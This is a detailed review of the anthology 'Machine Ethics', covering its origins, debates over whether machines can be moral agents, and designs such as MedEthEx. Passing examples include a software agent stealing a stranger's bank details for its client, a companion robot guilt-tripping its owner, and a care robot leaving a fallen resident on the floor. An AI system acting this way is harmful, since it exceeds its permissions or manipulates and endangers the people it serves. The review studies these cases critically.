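# Machine Ethics (Cambridge University Press, 2011), edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson

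## The book, its origins and its subject

*Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011) is a collection of 31 chapters by philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers on whether and how people could give machines ethical principles to guide the machines' own decisions. Its editors are Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who specialises in applied ethics. By then the field had a name, a symposium and a special issue of a journal, and a good part of the book comes from the symposium and the special issue.

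The editors arranged the book's 31 chapters, 538 pages in all, in five parts. Three chapters deal with the nature of machine ethics and two with its importance. Eight raise issues, such as whether a machine can be a moral agent and whether it could have legal rights. Fourteen present approaches, including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, logic programs, neural networks, Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. The last four offer visions of the field's future. Susan Anderson wrote or co-wrote five chapters, with at least one in every part except the second, so the editors' own position is unusually prominent for an anthology.

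### Ethics for machines and ethics for their users

In their general introduction, Anderson and Anderson distinguish machine ethics from the older study of how people should use machines, which treats the machine as a tool and always makes a human being responsible for keeping it from doing wrong. Machine ethics aims to give the machine itself ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that it can resolve the dilemmas it meets. The difference matters in practice because machines can be autonomous, which the editors define as able to carry out a substantial part of their behaviour without human intervention once their designers have finished with them. A Roomba, for example, moves around a room without the steering an ordinary vacuum cleaner needs, and an owner who had to supervise its every move would lose the benefit of having one.

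Their first example is a cash dispenser. Its designers have to make it very hard for the money to reach the wrong person, limit the damage to customer and bank if it does, protect the customer's privacy and keep the machine easy to use. They can manage this because they can foresee nearly everything a cash dispenser might do, whereas the designers of a robot that cares for old people can't foresee its behaviour so fully.

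The second example comes from a demonstration video of a small mobile robot that does little more than set and give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing indicates that she knows. The robot promises to tell her when her favourite show is on. When it does, she has guests and sends it away, and it answers, "You don't love me anymore." The editors object to the paternalism, the surveillance, promises from a machine that probably cannot weigh a promise against a more important duty, and the suggestion that it is capable of a loving relationship. They conclude that concern about the ethics of autonomous systems is overdue.

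The video is good evidence that very simple machines can behave in ethically doubtful ways, but weaker evidence that they need principles of their own. The manufacturer could have cut the lecture and the line about love from the script, as a matter of ordinary ethics for people who build machines. Only the promise calls for judgement on the spot, because an unforeseen emergency might justify breaking it.

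### From symposium to book

*Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson's 2010 article for *Scientific American*, gives a short timeline of the field. The computer scientist James Gips compared possible approaches in 1991, Roger Clarke criticised Asimov's laws in 1993, J. Storrs Hall introduced the expression "machine ethics" in 2000, and the Andersons proposed programming ethical principles into robots in 2004. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), an interview with the philosophers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, Michael Anderson recalled that most people then took the idea for science fiction. The project's first aims were therefore modest. It sought to give evidence that a system's behaviour can raise ethical concerns even if the system is not fully autonomous, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does.

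A series of workshops in Baden-Baden, which Iva Smit began chairing in 2002, had already brought several future contributors together. A larger meeting followed on 4–6 November 2005 in Arlington, Virginia, where AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics alongside seven others. The Andersons chaired it with Chris Armen, and its technical report contains nineteen papers. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the reviewers had rejected, complained that every paper on implementation used logic except one on neural networks, and that nobody had considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. None of the book's 31 chapter titles mentions reinforcement learning either.

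In July 2006 the Andersons guest-edited a special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* with eight articles on machine ethics. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction* (Anderson and Anderson, 2006), they gave the field the task of codifying what ethicists learn as they move towards consensus. In 2007 they published a survey article in *AI Magazine* and a report on the symposium in *Minds and Machines*.

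Many of the book's chapters can be traced to this run of publications or to earlier work. The first chapter has the same title as Moor (2006), *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, from the special issue, and several others have precursors among the symposium papers listed in AAAI (2005).

| Chapter | Earlier text | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moor, "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics" | 2006 special issue | Same title |
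| Allen, Wallach and Smit, "Why Machine Ethics?" | 2006 special issue | Same title |
| Powers, "Prospects for a Kantian Machine" | 2006 special issue | Same title |
| Gips, "Towards the Ethical Robot" | Paper of 1991, printed in a 1995 collection | Same title |
| Clarke, "Asimov's Laws of Robotics" | Two-part article, 1993–94 | Same title |
| Hall, "Ethics for Machines" | Essay of 2000 | Same title |
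| Floridi, "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" | 2004 article with J. W. Sanders | Same title |
| Grau, "There Is No 'I' in 'Robot'" | 2005 symposium | New subtitle |
| S. L. Anderson, "Machine Metaethics" and the chapter on Asimov's laws | One 2005 symposium paper | Subject divided between two chapters |
| McLaren, on computational models of ethical reasoning | 2005 symposium | New title |
| Guarini, on neural networks and moral principles | 2005 symposium | New title |
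| Bringsjord and colleagues, "Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory" | 2005 and 2006 papers on logic for robots | New approach |

*Why Machine Ethics?* (2011), by Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Smit, begins almost word for word as the 2006 article of the same title did, though driverless trains that appeared in "more complicated situations" now appear in "more complicated rail networks". The chapters by Deborah Johnson, John Sullins and Sherry Turkle also share their titles with journal articles of 2006 and 2007, but the titles alone do not show how much the text changed. New writing is most likely in the chapters by Steve Torrance and Drew McDermott, who had visibly moved on from their earlier conference papers, and in Susan Anderson's chapters on philosophical concerns and on breakthroughs in ethical theory. Many of the book's arguments date from 2004 to 2006, and those of Gips and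 Clarke from the early 1990s.

### Moor's kinds of agent

The first chapter supplied the vocabulary for the rest of the book. In it, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines by how values apply to them. Anderson and Anderson summarise the scheme in their introduction to the first part, and Moor restated it with further examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

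Every computer is a normative agent in the limited sense that it has a job, such as proving theorems or keeping an aeroplane on course, and people can assess how well it does that job without considering ethics. An ethical impact agent also does some good or harm in the world, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey in Qatar. It has replaced enslaved boys, though nobody programmed any ethics into it.

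The designers of an implicit ethical agent follow ethical principles and build the results into the machine, as with a bank machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit device that warns of another plane on a collision path. The machine itself has no access to those principles. An explicit ethical agent has access to its principles and uses them to choose what to do. It represents its situation, identifies the actions open to it, assesses each by some ethical theory and picks the best, much as a chess program represents the board, identifies the legal moves and rates them by how far they advance checkmate. Moor allowed that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree, and Anderson and Anderson mention a neural network that learns ethical behaviour from examples as a possible case in between.

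The last kind is the full ethical agent, and the standard example is a normal adult human. Full agents make ethical judgements across a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and have (or people think they have) consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor wondered whether "as if" versions of these qualities would be enough in a machine. Torrance held that only an organic being could qualify.

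Understanding that dispute requires two more terms. A moral agent is a being whose actions can be judged right or wrong and who, on many views, can be held responsible for them. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for that being's own sake.

Moor advised aiming for explicit agents because he thought full agents were too high a target for now and implicit ones too low. He gave the example of a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where human relief had been incompetent. The robot could keep track of far more information than people and might decide more fairly whom to help first. He added that a machine's competence does not settle whether to use it. A person could reasonably want to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot might choose it very well.

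The chapter gives three reasons for working on explicit agents: ethics is important; machines are gaining autonomy, which will in time force designers to make the governing principles explicit; and trying to program ethics would improve people's understanding of it. The editors concede in their summary that the first reason supports only implicit agents. The third would hold even if nobody ever used such a machine, so most of the practical case depends on the second.

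Moor raised three worries about the project: people have a limited understanding of ethics, they have a limited understanding of how learning works, and computers lack the common sense and knowledge of the world that ethical decisions require. In 2007 he called the lack of common sense probably the most serious objection, but replied that a robot without it might still do well enough in a limited set of situations.

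### "Machine Metaethics"

Susan Anderson accepted Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit agents but thought he had missed why it matters. In her chapter "Machine Metaethics", as Anderson and Anderson summarise it, she defines the ultimate goal of the field as building a machine that guides its own behaviour by one or more ideal ethical principles. Its designers may supply the principles or give the machine a way to learn them. In her view, the distinction matters because an explicit agent can justify its behaviour. She argues that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can state in understandable language the principle from which it calculated its action, and if they find that principle intuitively acceptable.

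*Robot Be Good* gives a second argument for principles. Programmers cannot anticipate every decision a robot will face, so they need to give it something that carries over to new cases. Either argument could fail without the other. One can test whether a principle extends correctly to new cases, but the chapter offers only plausibility to support its prediction that people will insist on a stated principle before they trust a machine.

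An obvious reply to all this is that nobody has a finished ethical theory to program. Anderson's answer is that nobody needs one. She rejects ethical relativism and points out that experts agree on many cases even though they disagree on others. Machines work in "specific, limited domains", so a theory that covers the domain will do, and where correct behaviour is in dispute people should not let machines act autonomously at all. Consistency, on the other hand, she does require, as a condition of rationality. Here she expects machines to do better than people, whose emotions carry them into treating like cases differently. (A machine would of course apply a mistaken principle just as consistently.)

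Susan Leigh Anderson takes her ethical theory from W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. She thinks this fits moral life better than any theory with a single absolute duty, such as the utilitarian duty to maximise good consequences. Ross did not provide a decision principle, meaning a rule for telling which action is right when duties conflict. Anderson proposes to learn one by generalising from cases whose right answers seem clear, and the editors' own programs attempt this.

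Susan Leigh Anderson would begin with a program that advises people on how to treat other people. Her reasons are partly pragmatic, but the more important one is that a machine that acts on moral principles has to take into account whether it has moral standing itself. If a robot could spare someone a slight injury by wrecking itself, for instance, the right choice depends on whether its own destruction matters morally. This question doesn't arise for a program that only advises humans on how to treat each other, and Anderson expects it to be particularly hard to answer.

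Some contributors want machines only to advise people on ethical decisions. Anderson and Anderson name Bruce McLaren, Helen Seville and Debora Field as unwilling to let machines make such decisions themselves. These contributors and those who want autonomous ethical machines would both next build programs that inform human judgement, but they disagree about whether such programs are a step towards autonomous machines or should be the final goal.

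### "Why Machine Ethics?"

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) makes the most direct argument for starting work on machine ethics at once. It opens with the philosopher Philippa Foot's runaway trolley, which will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Driverless trains were by then common at airports and had reached the Paris and Copenhagen metros. Allen, Wallach and Smit argue that something like Foot's case becomes more likely as rail networks grow more complex, and they call the trains of the day "ethically oblivious". They ask whether a train should take into account information that five workers are on one track and a child is on the other.

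The argument mainly concerns what engineers can foresee. Hundreds of people, often at different companies, build the parts of a modern system, and none of them may fully understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. Careful designers are then not enough, because they do not know what they would have to be careful about. Ordinary product safety is not enough either. Nobody need blame an autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm, any more than a toaster that catches fire, but that does little to protect the person harmed. To limit harm, the system must itself detect possible harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly. The authors call a machine that can do this an artificial moral agent. They set aside whether it would be a genuine moral agent and ask only that it act "as if" it were. They disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could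 have a mind, but thought the engineering could go ahead regardless. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Introduction*, the editors' preface to the second part, single out the point that such machines would not need free will, only behaviour that satisfies appropriate norms.

The examples are less persuasive than the argument. Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a certain credit card, and when he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, he found that a central computer had flagged the account as suspicious. He telephoned, and a human employee removed the flag. Allen and colleagues then ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. The credit card story shows that machines were already making decisions that affect people, but because a person fixed the problem, it supports human review at least as well as it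 supports moral machines. The trolley example fits poorly with Susan Anderson's rule that machines should not act alone where the right answer is in dispute, since people's intuitions about such cases differ.

Allen and his co-authors recognise much of the difficulty. Engineers are good at well-specified tasks, they write, but moral behaviour has no clear specification. Engineers could treat ethics as further constraints on a program, some hard and some open to compromise, but the result would be a "bounded morality" that stays inoffensive only while events fit what the designers predicted. This same limitation had made ethical machines seem necessary to them. They still call the work "necessary and inevitable", but also write that if artificial moral agents prove to have clear limits, people should rely less on autonomous systems and restore more human intervention in the machines' decisions.

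## Arguments over whether a machine can be a moral agent

Most of the eight chapters in the book's third part are about whether an artificial moral agent would be a moral agent in the full sense, a question that Allen, Wallach and Smit set aside. The contributors argue from definitions and premises, without experiments, and many of their disagreements depend on what they mean by "dilemma", "agent" or "responsibility".

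Brey (2014) describes a standard philosophical conception of a moral agent as a being that can reason about right and wrong, and that others expect to behave morally and hold accountable for what it does. Only rational adult humans qualify, which leaves out young children and animals. Contributors to the book who doubt that machines can be moral agents keep this conception or make it stricter, while the more optimistic contributors drop some of its requirements.

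### McDermott on temptation

Drew McDermott (2011), a computer scientist at Yale, argues in *What Matters to a Machine?* that ethical behaviour is extremely difficult to automate, because it requires "solving all of AI" and even that might not be enough. He complains that researchers had said little about what would make a machine ethical or unethical. They had simulated the evolution of altruism, tried to prove that a program would never commit some particular wrong, such as violating a person's privacy, and implemented theories of ethical reasoning, sometimes to build advisers.

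McDermott's reason for thinking that even a complete AI might fall short depends on what he counts as an ethical dilemma. In his model case, as Anderson and Anderson summarise the chapter, a person knows what she ought to do, but her own interest, or that of someone she cares about, tempts her to do otherwise. An example is a cashier who could keep an extra twenty dollars without anyone noticing. McDermott attributes such dilemmas, and the regret that follows them, to the peculiar architecture of the human brain, which he considers virtually impossible to automate. He concludes that people are very unlikely to build machines complex enough to act morally or immorally.

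Anderson and Anderson object that few ethicists would accept this definition. An ethical dilemma is usually a situation in which several actions are possible and the agent does not know which is right. A program that has to choose between two patients can face that kind of dilemma without being tempted.

The editors are right about what "dilemma" usually means, but McDermott could give up the word and keep most of his argument. He could say that a being that has never had to resist anything deserves no moral credit for its honesty. That may be so, though an honest machine would still be useful to a shopkeeper. His other claim, about "solving all of AI", is harder to dismiss because it concerns competence. If a machine has to understand most of what people understand before it can notice that a situation raises an ethical problem, it will often do the wrong thing, whether or not moral credit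 requires temptation.

### Torrance on sentience

Torrance (2005), in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, set out a position he called the Robust Response, which consists of four claims:

1. There is a crucial divide between organisms and "mere" machines.
2. Only organisms can have moral status in their own right, whether they arise naturally or people synthesise them.
3. Only beings that can feel are proper subjects of moral concern or of moral appraisal.
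4. Only organisms can feel.

On this view, a machine can therefore be neither a moral patient nor a moral agent, though an artificial organism could be both.

Torrance drew support from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-creation. A living cell sustains itself by exchanging material with its surroundings and maintaining a boundary against them. In recent versions of the theory, this activity gives the cell purposes of its own, whereas a machine has only the purposes that its makers and observers attribute to it. Torrance acknowledged a dispute over whether anything non-biological could be autopoietic. He added that an autopoietic artefact would no longer clearly be a machine, so the Robust Response would not apply to it. This makes the position hard to refute, since its defenders can reclassify any counterexample as an organism.

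Torrance acknowledged that the third claim is the hardest to defend. He imagined the owners of a ski resort letting a computer decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. He also borrowed an example from David Calverley, another contributor, in which a software agent steals a stranger's bank details to make a purchase for its client. People may feel that such systems are accountable in a way that a faulty cable car is not, even though they don't think the systems have interests. Torrance accepted that one could make a reasonable case for accountability without rights. The Robust Response rules this out, because it holds that only moral patients can be moral agents. But the appeal to autopoiesis better explains why a being might matter than why only such a being could be accountable for its actions.

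Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *General Introduction*, write that Torrance argued for the organic requirement, but he was more tentative. He wrote that the position "may well be wrong" and left open whether it was true. In a much expanded version of the paper, he again said only that the organic view might be incorrect but deserved to be taken seriously. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, considered conscious satisfaction and suffering in non-biological beings. He thought such beings would need properties analogous to certain key features of living things, and that scientists would have to work out which ones.

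Torrance (2011), in *Machine Ethics and the Idea of a More-Than-Human Moral World*, separates practical machine ethics, which builds things, from philosophical machine ethics, which asks what moral agency and moral value are and whether artificial agents could have moral status. Some practical aims, such as care robots and advisers for clinicians, are close to market, while others, such as a "genuine" moral agent with a status equal to a human being's, are distant. The chapter opens with a passage from the scientist James Lovelock about using technology with the health of the Earth in mind, rather than that of people. Torrance compares outlooks that put human beings, information, living creatures or whole ecosystems at the centre of ethics. A reader who accepts that moral concern extends beyond humans therefore still has to decide what else it covers, and to weigh the claims of machines against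 those of animals and forests.

Torrance's doubts about the moral status of machines give little reason not to build ethical ones, as his 2009 magazine article *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* shows. He calls beings with duties moral "producers" and beings to whom others owe duties moral "consumers". Chickens may be only consumers, while a battlefield robot that decides whom to shoot might be only a producer, since it has no feelings that others could have a duty to respect. Even if non-sentient robots can be neither, he argues, people will need a "paraethics" for them, with carefully formulated guidelines for each field in which they work. These would cover how robots treat people and themselves, and how people treat robots.

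### Whitby and Johnson on the people behind the machine

Blay Whitby's chapter, "On Computable Morality", examines machines as moral advisers and separates whether computers can give moral advice from whether they should. In related work from 2008, he noted that developers had already tried systems that advise on patient care and on entitlement to social benefits. He proposed asking under what circumstances, if any, people should accept a moral judgement from a machine. Whitby is only partly a doubter, because he thought such circumstances existed, and he considered the practical problems urgent for that reason.

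Deborah Johnson raises more fundamental doubts in "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006). She starts from a traditional account of action with five conditions. The agent must have mental states that give it a reason to act, including an intending to act. There must be outward behaviour, the mental states must cause it, it must have an effect in the world, and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed by it. Johnson thinks computer systems can meet every condition except the first. Even if one described a program's internal states as beliefs and desires, she argues, none of them would be an intending to act, because intendings arise from an agent's freedom.

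Johnson argues that computers are not morally neutral. Unlike a falling rock, a computer system is designed to respond to inputs in certain ways, and its designers' intentions remain built into it. When a person acts with the system, she holds, the designer, the system and the user all contribute to the action, and moral evaluation should consider all three.

The weak point in her case is freedom, which two other contributors disagree about. Selmer Bringsjord had used a robot called PERI that could hold a globe or drop it, where dropping it represented a morally bad act. He argued that PERI does not choose freely, because its program determines what it does, and if a programmer added a random element, chance would determine it instead. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, replied that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way, so if Bringsjord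 were right, humans would not be moral agents either. This reply works against anyone who thinks freedom requires the absence of all prior causes, but it is weaker against a philosopher who thinks freedom consists in acting for reasons of one's own, because PERI does not obviously have any.

### Floridi and Sullins lower the bar

In their 2004 article, "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted what they called a "mind-less morality", one that does not wait for philosophers to explain free will and consciousness. Their main tool is the level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to take into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

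- Interactivity: the system and its environment act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its internal state without an immediate outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders argue that an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, and that its conduct is bad when the harm exceeds a tolerance that observers have agreed on. They separate accountability from responsibility. An artificial agent can be accountable for harm because it is the source, although it makes no sense to blame it. The suitable response is to modify, disconnect or delete it.

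John Sullins builds on this approach but requires more. His 2006 article starts with guide dogs, which are a kind of technology because people breed and train them for human purposes. Yet people praise the dog as well as the trainer. He takes this to suggest that the usual model, in which a user wields a tool and bears all the blame, is too simple. He leaves out remote-controlled machines, because their operators do the moral reasoning. For other robots, he asks three questions. Is the robot significantly autonomous, in the engineering sense that nobody directly controls it? Is its behaviour so complex that an observer has to explain it by some intention to do good or harm? And does its behaviour make sense only if we assume the robot has a responsibility to someone else?

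A machine can meet Sullins's conditions with only apparent intentions and beliefs, provided they play a part in how it deals with moral problems. But he says that a robot caregiver, to qualify, must have programming complex enough that it "understands its role" in the health care system, and that nobody yet offers such a machine. Elsewhere he calls the modest robots of his day moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. The two statements are compatible only if agency comes in degrees, and the article does not explain how much agency makes a machine responsible. He would treat less capable robots in policing or war like guard dogs and put most of the blame on their owners and operators.

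To see how the positions differ, suppose a care home has a robot that patrols at night. When it sees a resident out of bed, it speaks to her, waits, and calls a nurse if she does not go back to bed. After many false alarms, it learns to wait longer. One night a resident falls, and the robot leaves her on the floor for an hour before it calls anyone.

The robot easily meets Floridi's criteria. It responds to residents, starts its rounds without a prompt, and has changed its own rule about when to call. It can also cause harm, and leaving a resident on the floor for an hour surely exceeds any reasonable tolerance. It is therefore a moral agent that acted badly, and the home should correct or withdraw it. But this holds only at the level of abstraction of someone watching in the corridor. To an engineer who can see the learning procedure, the robot has only followed a fixed rule for adjusting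 its waiting time, so it does not count as adaptable.

The same robot probably fails Sullins's standards. It is autonomous, but the length of the wait fully explains the delay, so nobody needs to suppose that the robot intended harm or believed it had a duty to the resident. A more sophisticated robot that sometimes put off other tasks to sit with a frightened resident might pass.

Johnson would deny that either robot is a moral agent, because neither intends to act. She would ask who decided that the robot should learn from false alarms, whether that person considered falls, and why the home had no nurse on the corridor. Floridi could answer that tracing the harm to the robot does not excuse those people. That is true in theory, but a manager who reads that the robot was accountable may well stop looking for the people responsible.

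### Acting rightly and being responsible

Susan Anderson (2011) thinks much of this debate is irrelevant to machine ethics. Her *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* begins with the worry that ethics may not be computable. She answers with act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net good for everyone affected. On the version that counts only pleasure and displeasure, a machine could multiply the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or displeasure for each possible act, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. The numbers are hard to get, but a human utilitarian would need the same ones. Since Anderson rejects utilitarianism as inadequate, the example proves only that one well-known theory is computable, and she still has to show the same for a theory she accepts.

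Another objection comes from virtue ethics, which puts the question of what sort of person to be before the question of what to do. Anderson replies that only machines' actions are at issue, so a theory about actions is appropriate.

Susan Leigh Anderson answers doubts about moral agency by distinguishing being morally responsible for an act from doing the morally correct act and being able to justify it by an acceptable principle. She had given this answer in much the same words since at least 2007. She grants that responsibility requires intentionality and, in some sense, free will, and that it would be difficult to establish that a machine has either. But she argues that a machine needs neither to do the right thing and cite the principle it followed. Feelings are a harder case, because a person has to be sensitive to suffering to act well. Anderson suggests that engineers might train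 a machine to take suffering into account even if it feels nothing, and points out that emotions can also interfere with good judgement.

This answers McDermott's point about temptation. A machine that never wants to do wrong can still do right, and its users lose nothing if it deserves no credit. It does not answer his point about "solving all of AI". Anderson treats gathering the facts as a separate problem from calculating the right act, but the night robot went wrong because it could not tell a resident on the floor from one out of bed, and no principle would have helped it until it could.

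Susan Anderson's distinction between following ethical principles and being morally responsible removes most of her practical disagreement with Torrance. He can deny that a non-sentient robot is a genuine moral agent and still want it to follow guidelines, and she wants it to follow principles without calling it responsible. The remaining question is whether a machine could be a moral patient, which her distinction doesn't address. That question was one of her reasons for wanting to begin with advisory programs. In the 2021 interview, which Anderson and colleagues published as a discussion, she said provisionally that people need not worry about respecting machines' autonomy until the machines show the qualities of full ethical agents, which she and Michael Anderson do not attempt to build.

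Johnson agrees with Anderson that the machine is not responsible. Her remaining objection would be that Anderson does not say who is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes people as morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes for which praise or blame would be appropriate. If a robot can choose the act and give the justification, the voluntary human action behind it may be a purchase or a decision in a design meeting years earlier. Anderson's distinction is compatible with an account of responsibility that covers such cases, but it does not supply one.

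The distinction also depends on what it means to justify an act. Anderson has compared her demand for explicit principles to Kant's contrast between acting from a sense of duty and merely acting in accordance with it. But Kant's agent consciously acts for the sake of the principle. A machine that prints the rule it used to calculate its answer gives people something useful to inspect and dispute, but it need not have accepted the rule as a reason. According to BioEdge, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow has since argued that ethical decisions involve an element of personal responsibility that other decisions lack. If he is right, Anderson cannot leave out responsibility and still call the result a full ethical decision, though she could call it good behaviour, which is most of what she needs.

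### Companions and legal persons

Sherry Turkle's "Authenticity in the Age of Digital Companions" (2007), in the book's second part, shows that a machine can raise moral problems even if everyone agrees that it is not a moral agent. Turkle describes taking her daughter to an exhibition on Darwin that included live giant tortoises. The girl thought a robot would have done just as well, because the tortoises did so little. Turkle studied people's attachments to robots that act as if they have feelings and needs, and worried that people were starting not to care whether the feelings were real. The reminder robot that told its owner "You don't love me anymore" is a small example. Anderson's distinction offers limited help here, because even if a companion always said the kindest thing, Turkle would still ask whether an old person should receive comfort from something that cannot care about her.

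David Calverley thinks that a conscious machine might one day claim legal rights and that people should discuss the possibility now, though he admits that some find the idea of rights for metal and silicon absurd. Lawyers already distinguish a legal person from a human being, since a corporation can own property and be sued without having a body or feelings. A legislature could therefore give a machine some legal standing for practical reasons, without settling whether it is a moral patient. Sullins, by contrast, thinks a robot that passed all three of his tests would have moral rights as well as responsibilities, and even one that didn't pass them all could deserve enough consideration that people would need a good reason to destroy it.

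Floridi, Sullins and Johnson mean different things by "agent". For Floridi, calling a machine an agent commits the speaker to judging and correcting its conduct. For Sullins, it also commits the speaker to granting the machine rights. For Johnson, it commits the speaker to blaming the machine, which is why she withholds the word. Philosophical argument can clarify these commitments and show when someone has moved from one to another without noticing. But it can't establish whether a care home's night robot will call a nurse in time, so someone has to test the robot.

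## Designs and programs for ethical machines, and how they were tested

Most of the fourteen chapters in the book's fourth part propose a way to build an ethical machine. Several authors support their proposals only with arguments, which can expose a flaw in a design but cannot show that it would work. Others use formal logic to prove that a machine will obey whatever rules people give it. A few wrote programs and compared the output with human judgements. A close match means that the program answers as those people would, so its value depends on how good their judgements are.

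### Asimov, utilitarianism and Kant

Two chapters reject Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The laws forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, require it to obey humans unless that would break the first law, and require it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Roger Clarke finds them ambiguous and inconsistent. For example, they do not settle what counts as harm or what a robot should do when two people give it contradictory orders. Susan Anderson argues that Asimov himself refuted the laws in "The Bicentennial Man", where bullies order a virtuous and intelligent robot to destroy itself and it has to obey because obedience ranks above self-preservation.

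Christopher Grau considers utilitarianism, the theory a programmer could most easily turn into arithmetic. He thinks it might suit robots in their dealings with each other, but he is wary of robots applying it to people, since it can require sacrificing one person to benefit others.

Thomas Powers proposes a machine that applies Kant's test, which tells people to act only on a maxim (a personal rule of action) that they could will as a universal law. A commuter's plan to read a stranger's newspaper instead of buying one fails the test, because if everyone did this there would be no newspaper to read. The machine would universalise each maxim, classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory, and check the result against its existing maxims. It would need common sense to work out what happens when everyone acts alike, and a logic that lets it withdraw a conclusion when an exception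 turns up. It would also need a better reason for keeping an old maxim and rejecting a new one that contradicts it than the fact that the old one came first.

### Proving that a robot obeys its code

Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed in 2006 that programmers write a robot's ethical code in deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. They wanted proofs that the robot takes only permissible actions and performs every obligatory one, as far as ties and conflicts between actions allow. To show this was feasible, they encoded a deontic logic in Athena, their framework for building and checking proofs. They thought formal proof might be the best available way to make people trust a robot, provided someone could explain the proof in ordinary English.

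Bringsjord and colleagues (2011), in *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory*, want robots to reason about logical systems as well as within them. They draw on the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that sophisticated human thinking goes beyond working inside one formal system. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them, to describe mappings that preserve structure. A military robot could then, in principle, reason about its code of conduct rather than only apply it. The chapter introduces the approach but does not offer final results.

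A proof shows only that the robot's acts follow from the code and a description of the situation, which is a weaker guarantee than the decisions "guaranteed to be ethically correct" in the paper's subtitle. The proof would still hold if the code permitted a massacre and the robot committed one, or if the robot's camera mistook a farmer for a soldier and the description was therefore wrong. The 2006 proposal was not tied to any particular ethical content.

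Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya present logic programs that work out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. Michael and Susan Anderson accept that such systems are further evidence that machines can compute ethics, but object that the systems do not supply the principles a machine needs.

McLaren (2011), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, doubts that deduction suits ethics. He argues that ethical principles are too abstract to apply formally, that philosophers do not agree on a theory, and that programming any candidate theory requires simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. He and the Andersons both used particular cases, but the Andersons used them to find a rule.

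### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with a program named Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It calculated utility from pleasure, rated from −2 to 2, and likelihood, set at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. They moved on from utilitarianism because most ethicists think it can violate individual rights, but they kept the idea that ethical considerations come in degrees.

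Their next program, MedEthEx, deals with one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and a health care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has three prima facie duties: to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

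An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Trying again scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists' answer is to accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. The program subtracts the scores of the rejected action from those of the preferred one:

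(−2, −2, +2) − (+2, +2, −1) = (−4, −4, +3)

Harm and benefit both count heavily against accepting, and autonomy outweighs them.

Inductive logic programming then finds a rule that fits such triples. The system starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other. It raises the minimum difference for each duty until the rule no longer covers any negative example. If this also excludes a positive example, the system adds another clause to cover it. One action counts as preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy at least one clause. MedEthEx learned from four positive examples and four negative ones, which were the same cases with the two actions swapped.

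| Training case | Accepted answer | Differences (harm, good, autonomy) | Clause that covers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4, −4, +3 | Autonomy at least 3 |
| Patient refuses a drug for minor relief because of a false rumour | Accept | 0, −2, +2 | Harm at least −1, good at least −3, autonomy at least −1 |
| Patient in denial about cancer refuses chemotherapy | Try again | +2, +2, −2 | Harm at least 1, autonomy at least −2 |
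| Depressed patient refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth | Try again | 0, +4, −2 | Good at least 3, autonomy at least −2 |

The worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

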